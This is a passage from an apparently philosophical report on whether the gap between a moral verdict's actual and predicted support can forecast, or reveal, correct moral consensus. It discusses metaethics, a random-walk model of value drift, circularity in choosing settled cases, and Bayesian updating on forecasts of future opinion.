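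These accounts give a researcher conditions to look for, but some of the conditions are themselves moral. Buchanan and Powell acknowledge this kind of circularity. Discrimination prevents people from showing what they can do, so societies are best placed to judge human rights once they have already put many of those rights into practice. A defender of hierarchy could object that this builds the conclusion into the procedure. Part of the objection has a factual answer, since anyone can check that a woman without schooling had no chance to show the ability she supposedly lacked. The rest is harder to answer, because someone who believes that moral authority lies in scripture has no obvious reason to think that a more inclusive discussion will get closer to the truth.

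### What "correct" can mean

Whether a later consensus can count as correct depends partly on what makes a moral verdict correct. For a realist, a consensus can only be evidence that a verdict is correct, because everyone could agree and still be mistaken.

Constructivists hold that valid norms are those people would reach through some ideal procedure of reasoning. On this view, actual opinion is informative to the extent that actual debate resembles the ideal. Buchanan and Powell point out that real debates always fall short, and that any estimate of how far is itself uncertain.

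Expressivists think that moral claims express attitudes instead of describing facts. Many of them still call some moral claims true, a position called quasi-realism. When an expressivist calls the later consensus on slavery correct, she is endorsing it. She can accept that opinion moves towards the correct verdict under good conditions, but for her that is itself a moral judgment about the change in opinion, so she can't use it as neutral support for that change.

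The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* illustrates a crude form of relativism with Jane, who says that eating meat is wrong, and Eric, who says that it is permitted. If each is only reporting a personal attitude, both are right and there is no answer for a later consensus to reveal. Other relativists judge a verdict by the moral code of a society. By that standard, any consensus, earlier or later, is almost by definition correct for the society that holds it. A gap measured today would then be, at best, evidence of what will be correct in 2056, not evidence that people are wrong now.

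### If values wandered at random

Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, describes an objection that applies to most of these views. Future people will judge us harshly, just as we judge people in the past, but the changes in between might be random, in which case calling them progress would only be judging the past by today's standards. The comments on *Moral progress vs the simple passage of time* include a more precise version. Even if a society's values took a random walk, with each step in an arbitrary direction, the past would look like an approach to the present, because more recent values have had less time to drift and so are, on average, closer to our own.

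An invented society shows the effect. It has 100 moral questions, each with a yes or no verdict. In every generation each verdict has a 10% chance of flipping for no reason at all. The expected agreement between two generations is:

agreement = 50% + 50% × 0.8ᵗ

Here t is the number of generations between them, and 0.8 comes from 1 − 2 × 0.1.

| Generation | Agrees with generation 5 on | Agrees with generation 9 on |
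|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 63% |
| 5 | 100% | 70% |
| 7 | 82% | 82% |
| 9 | 70% | 100% |

Historians in generation 9 see their ancestors getting steadily closer to the right answers, just as historians in generation 5 did when they looked back. But if generation 5's historians could have looked ahead, they would have seen a decline, with their descendants abandoning three in ten of their verdicts. Another commenter makes the same point about real people, saying that someone from 500 years ago would admire our technology but think we live in a time of moral decay.

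Real opinion has probably not wandered at random like this, and Huemer's three reasons are a fair reply to the claim that it has. A random walk can be expected to move closer only to the point where it ends. If a researcher wrote down a moral outlook in advance, the invented society would agree with it about half the time on average after many generations. She could run the same test on real history by picking a writer from 1800 at random, listing the writer's verdicts, and checking whether later opinion moved towards them. Picking a writer because we now admire him would spoil the test, since present opinion, the endpoint, would have influenced the choice.

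Moral views can change in a consistent direction without people learning which views are correct. The commenter who described the random walk also sketches how this could happen. Moral ideas may spread because they sound good, help people solve practical problems, make people happier, or lead people to have more children. If wealth weakens the practical pressures, ideas that sound good will win more often. Some of the resulting changes would be improvements, but that would be no reason to trust the next one. The commenter admits to making the model up on the spot, but it fits an earlier difficulty with animal welfare, where people may overstate their support for admirable-sounding policies. The appeal of ideas that sound good could then produce both the positive gap and the later consensus.

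Karnofsky replies that he never claimed that society today is morally better overall. He endorses particular changes, such as the acceptance of homosexuality, and asks readers whether they do too. He also doesn't plan to defer to whatever he will believe in the future. He cares about what he would think after more learning and reflection. A poll in 2056 will record what people think by then, which is evidence of what they would think on reflection only if they have reflected in the meantime.

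In later essays, Hanson raises a different worry, which he calls cultural drift. He argues that in the past many small cultures competed, and those with harmful norms tended to die out or copy their neighbours. Today there are a few large cultures, peace and wealth shield them from the effects of their mistakes, and their norms change faster. He fears they are drifting into habits they can't sustain, and his main example is low birth rates. He judges norms by whether a culture can survive with them, though someone could think that a dying culture had the correct morals. But if he is right about how norms now spread, global agreement is weak evidence that a moral view is correct, because it may come from one large culture making one mistake.

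### Telling drift from learning

Hanson thinks Huemer's trend fails a test for whether people have been learning moral truths. Rational learners can't predict which way their own beliefs will move, because if they could, they would already have changed them. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that a practice is wrong. She is about to receive evidence that points to "wrong" 70% of the time if the practice is wrong and 30% of the time if it isn't. Her belief will move to either 70% or 30%, and she considers the two equally likely, so her expected belief is still 50%. Hanson therefore expects rational learning to produce a random walk in beliefs, whereas Huemer describes a steady trend.

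An onlooker who already knew that the practice was wrong would expect something else:

expected new belief = 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%

Huemer thinks he knows the answer, so he can expect learning to look like a trend. This helps his case less when the trend has lasted for centuries, because people in 1900 could see what had happened since 1800 and might have drawn conclusions from it.

By the same reasoning, if the gap rule works, opinion is predictable from information that already exists, so the public as a whole is not learning as quickly as it could. In Prelec's model, this happens because people don't know how everyone else has voted. Hanson expects people who are aware of others' moral beliefs to learn mostly from those beliefs. Where people misjudge one another's opinions, as white Americans did in 1968, that kind of learning is slow, and average opinion can follow a predictable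 path even if each person reasons well. The gap rule could therefore succeed whether it is knowledge or fashion that spreads slowly.

Other evidence would separate the two better:

- Verdicts that people have learned should last. In the invented society, 65% of the verdicts that flip will flip again within ten generations (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Reversals on real questions should become rarer as evidence builds up.
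- Societies with little contact should reach the same verdicts. Random wandering would leave two isolated societies agreeing on about half of their questions. More agreement than that would suggest a common cause, though the cause could be wealth.
- The pace of change should match the pace at which people get relevant information or experience, as Hanson points out. Opinion that moves only when a practice stops being profitable looks more like adjustment to circumstances.
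- People who hear the best case for both sides should move in the direction that the wider public took later. A researcher can test this on a current question by choosing the participants at random and keeping a control group.

Good results on all four would make it likely that people changed their minds for reasons. Whether those reasons were good is a further moral question that counting opinions cannot settle.

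### Who decides which cases are settled

The claim that the historical cases met the right conditions is circular. Abolition is in the answer key because almost everyone now condemns slavery, including whoever compiles the key. The compiler then finds that opinion moved towards the correct answer, which was almost guaranteed because she took her answers from current opinion. A compiler using the same method in 1937 could have listed compulsory sterilisation as a moral achievement.

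This circularity also makes it impossible to estimate r. On a list of questions that count as settled because people now agree on them, the winning verdict always counts as correct. The list can't include a correct verdict that lost, since hardly anybody today would recognise it as correct.

A defender of the test can reply that people condemn slavery because it takes away people's freedom by force and separates parents from their children, not because of polls. They may be more certain that slavery is wrong than they are of any theory about consensus. Someone can reasonably trust a new thermometer after it reads low in ice and high in boiling water, even without another thermometer to compare it with. Similarly, someone who is sure that slavery is wrong can use that case to check the gap rule.

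This reply works well in the case of slavery, but only for people who share the verdict. About a third of Americans don't support same-sex marriage, and most of the world's governments don't recognise it. An opponent who ran the same check would mark the gap rule's forecast of 2013 as a moral failure. An answer key that both sides could accept would have to leave out same-sex marriage, and would then contain mainly questions on which nobody needs guidance.

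The researcher could instead choose cases by how opinion changed. She would ask raters to score each debate on Buchanan and Powell's conditions, ideally without telling them which side won. The cases in this report would get mixed scores. Enslaved people had almost no part in the British debate about the slave trade. Many southern states kept most Black citizens from voting until the mid-1960s, when white opinion on segregation had already changed considerably. Gay Americans argued publicly for themselves, but in 2003 no state had yet issued marriage licences to same-sex couples, so nobody could know the effects of same-sex marriage.

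Eugenics would score badly, because its supporters relied on false genetics and the people they wanted to sterilise had little say. Its reversal is therefore compatible with the claim that opinion improves under good conditions. But an analyst who looks for a missing condition after each reversal will always find one, so the raters have to score the conditions before considering whether the consensus lasted. The researcher could then test part of the claim by checking whether a consensus that formed under better conditions lasted longer.

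The claim that the gap predicted how opinion later changed requires no moral assumptions, but it has little support so far. On segregation and same-sex marriage, the majority rule gave the same forecast, and on the death penalty, the surprisingly popular side later lost support.

### From settled questions to open ones

The last step of the argument is an induction from past disputes to present ones. The philosopher Michael Smith reasoned similarly in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He expected fully informed and rational people to resolve today's disputes because moral argument has tended to bring people to agree. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* objects that opinions can converge for reasons that have nothing to do with rational argument. If they can, a realist needs separate evidence that people in the past came to agree for the right reasons, and so does anyone who uses the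 gap rule's record on past disputes to support its verdicts on open questions.

Even if earlier agreement was rational, the questions still open may differ from the settled ones, because the easy ones get settled first. Suppose a society starts with 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, and over a century it settles 90% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones. Then 82% of the 55 settled questions are easy, and 89% of the 45 open ones are hard. A method that did well on the settled questions would have succeeded mostly on easy ones.

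Another difference is that people subjected to slavery and segregation could say what was being done to them, whereas others have to speak for animals, embryos and people who don't exist yet. Disputes about these latter groups are partly about who is entitled to speak for them, and the inclusive conversation that Kitcher describes has no agreed list of participants.

Huemer's liberal trend also has no clear direction on some open questions. Opponents of abortion think they are extending equal moral standing to unborn children, while supporters of legal abortion think they are defending women's freedom and dignity. Each side can present its position as the natural next step after the abolition of slavery. Euthanasia raises the same difficulty, because respecting individual choice and protecting vulnerable patients are both liberal concerns.

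A comment on an article in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, discusses a related problem with AI systems that give philosophical advice. The right way to reason where people can check the answers may not be right where they can't. The commenter suggests considering whether a method's principles are plausible in themselves, as well as its record. To apply this to the gap between actual and predicted support, we would ask of each open question why people would underestimate support for the correct verdict. One plausible answer is that its supporters have seen how the practice works and other people haven't. Growing support could also explain the gap, but it is no reason to think that the verdict is correct.

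### A forecast without an answer key

The gap between a verdict's actual and predicted popularity may help to forecast later opinion even if we don't assume that opinion moves towards the truth. Scoring the forecast doesn't require knowing which verdict is morally correct, so people who disagree about the moral question can agree on how to score it.

Someone who only wants to forecast moral opinion can also look at people's circumstances instead of searching for insight. *Predicting Future Morality*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, starts from Hanson's view that moral attitudes follow changes in how people live, and adds that there is probably a delay. Its example is the sexual revolution after the introduction of the contraceptive pill. If a new technology changes some people's verdicts before others', perception lag could make the new verdict surprisingly popular, and the verdict would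 then spread with the technology.

According to the same discussion, people forecasting moral change tend to predict that others will come to agree with them once doing the right thing becomes easier. One commenter suggests checking for this by asking forecasters to name something they do *not* consider moral but expect more people to accept. A gap survey has an advantage here because it can select verdicts the researcher dislikes.

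Probabilities for several possible outcomes are also more useful than a single predicted winner. In *Future value change*, Hopster (2022) notes that people might come to hold a vast range of values, and he tries to narrow that range to realistic possibilities and risks. For the gap rule, this would mean replacing "condemnation will win" with, for example, a 55% chance of a consensus for condemnation by 2056, a 15% chance of a consensus for acceptance, and a 30% chance of neither.

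### Whether expected future morality gives anyone a reason now

In *The normative significance of future moral revolutions* (2022), Danaher and Hopster ask how the prospect of moral change should affect people's present outlook. They describe eight possible responses and endorse none of them. The responses differ in how sure people are about the coming change, whether they concern action or belief, and which ethical and metaethical assumptions they need.

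The difference between belief and action matters most for the gap. Take belief first, and someone who thinks it 30% likely that a practice is wrong. She expects a 70% chance of a later consensus against it if it is wrong, and a 50% chance if it isn't, since opinion can turn against harmless things too. Her overall forecast of such a consensus is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 50% = 56%. If she somehow learned that the consensus was certain to come, Bayes' rule would raise her belief that the practice is wrong:

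0.3 × 0.7 / 0.56 = 37.5%

If she learned that it would not come, her belief would fall to 0.3 × 0.3 / 0.44 = 20.5%. Now suppose that a survey finds a large positive gap for condemnation, and that this raises her forecast from 56% to 80%. If the survey bears on the moral question only through what it tells her about future opinion, her new belief is:

0.8 × 37.5% + 0.2 × 20.5% = 34.1%

The 24-point rise in the forecast has moved her moral belief by 4 points. Someone who thinks a consensus is equally likely whether or not the practice is wrong should not change their moral belief, while someone who expects opinion to drift towards error should change it in the opposite direction.

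Reasons for action can be stronger, because they don't depend on future people being right. A legislature that writes rules for a pension fund meant to last fifty years has to consider what its successors will tolerate. A university that names a building after a donor may want to avoid having to rename it. A person may care what her grandchildren will think of her. Someone who is confident about where opinion is going can prepare for it, while someone who expects upheaval but can't tell in which direction has reason to prefer decisions that people can undo.

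People who think the coming consensus is a mistake can also use the forecast. It gives them a reason to argue harder while most people still agree with them, or to write legal protections for dissenters before they need them themselves.
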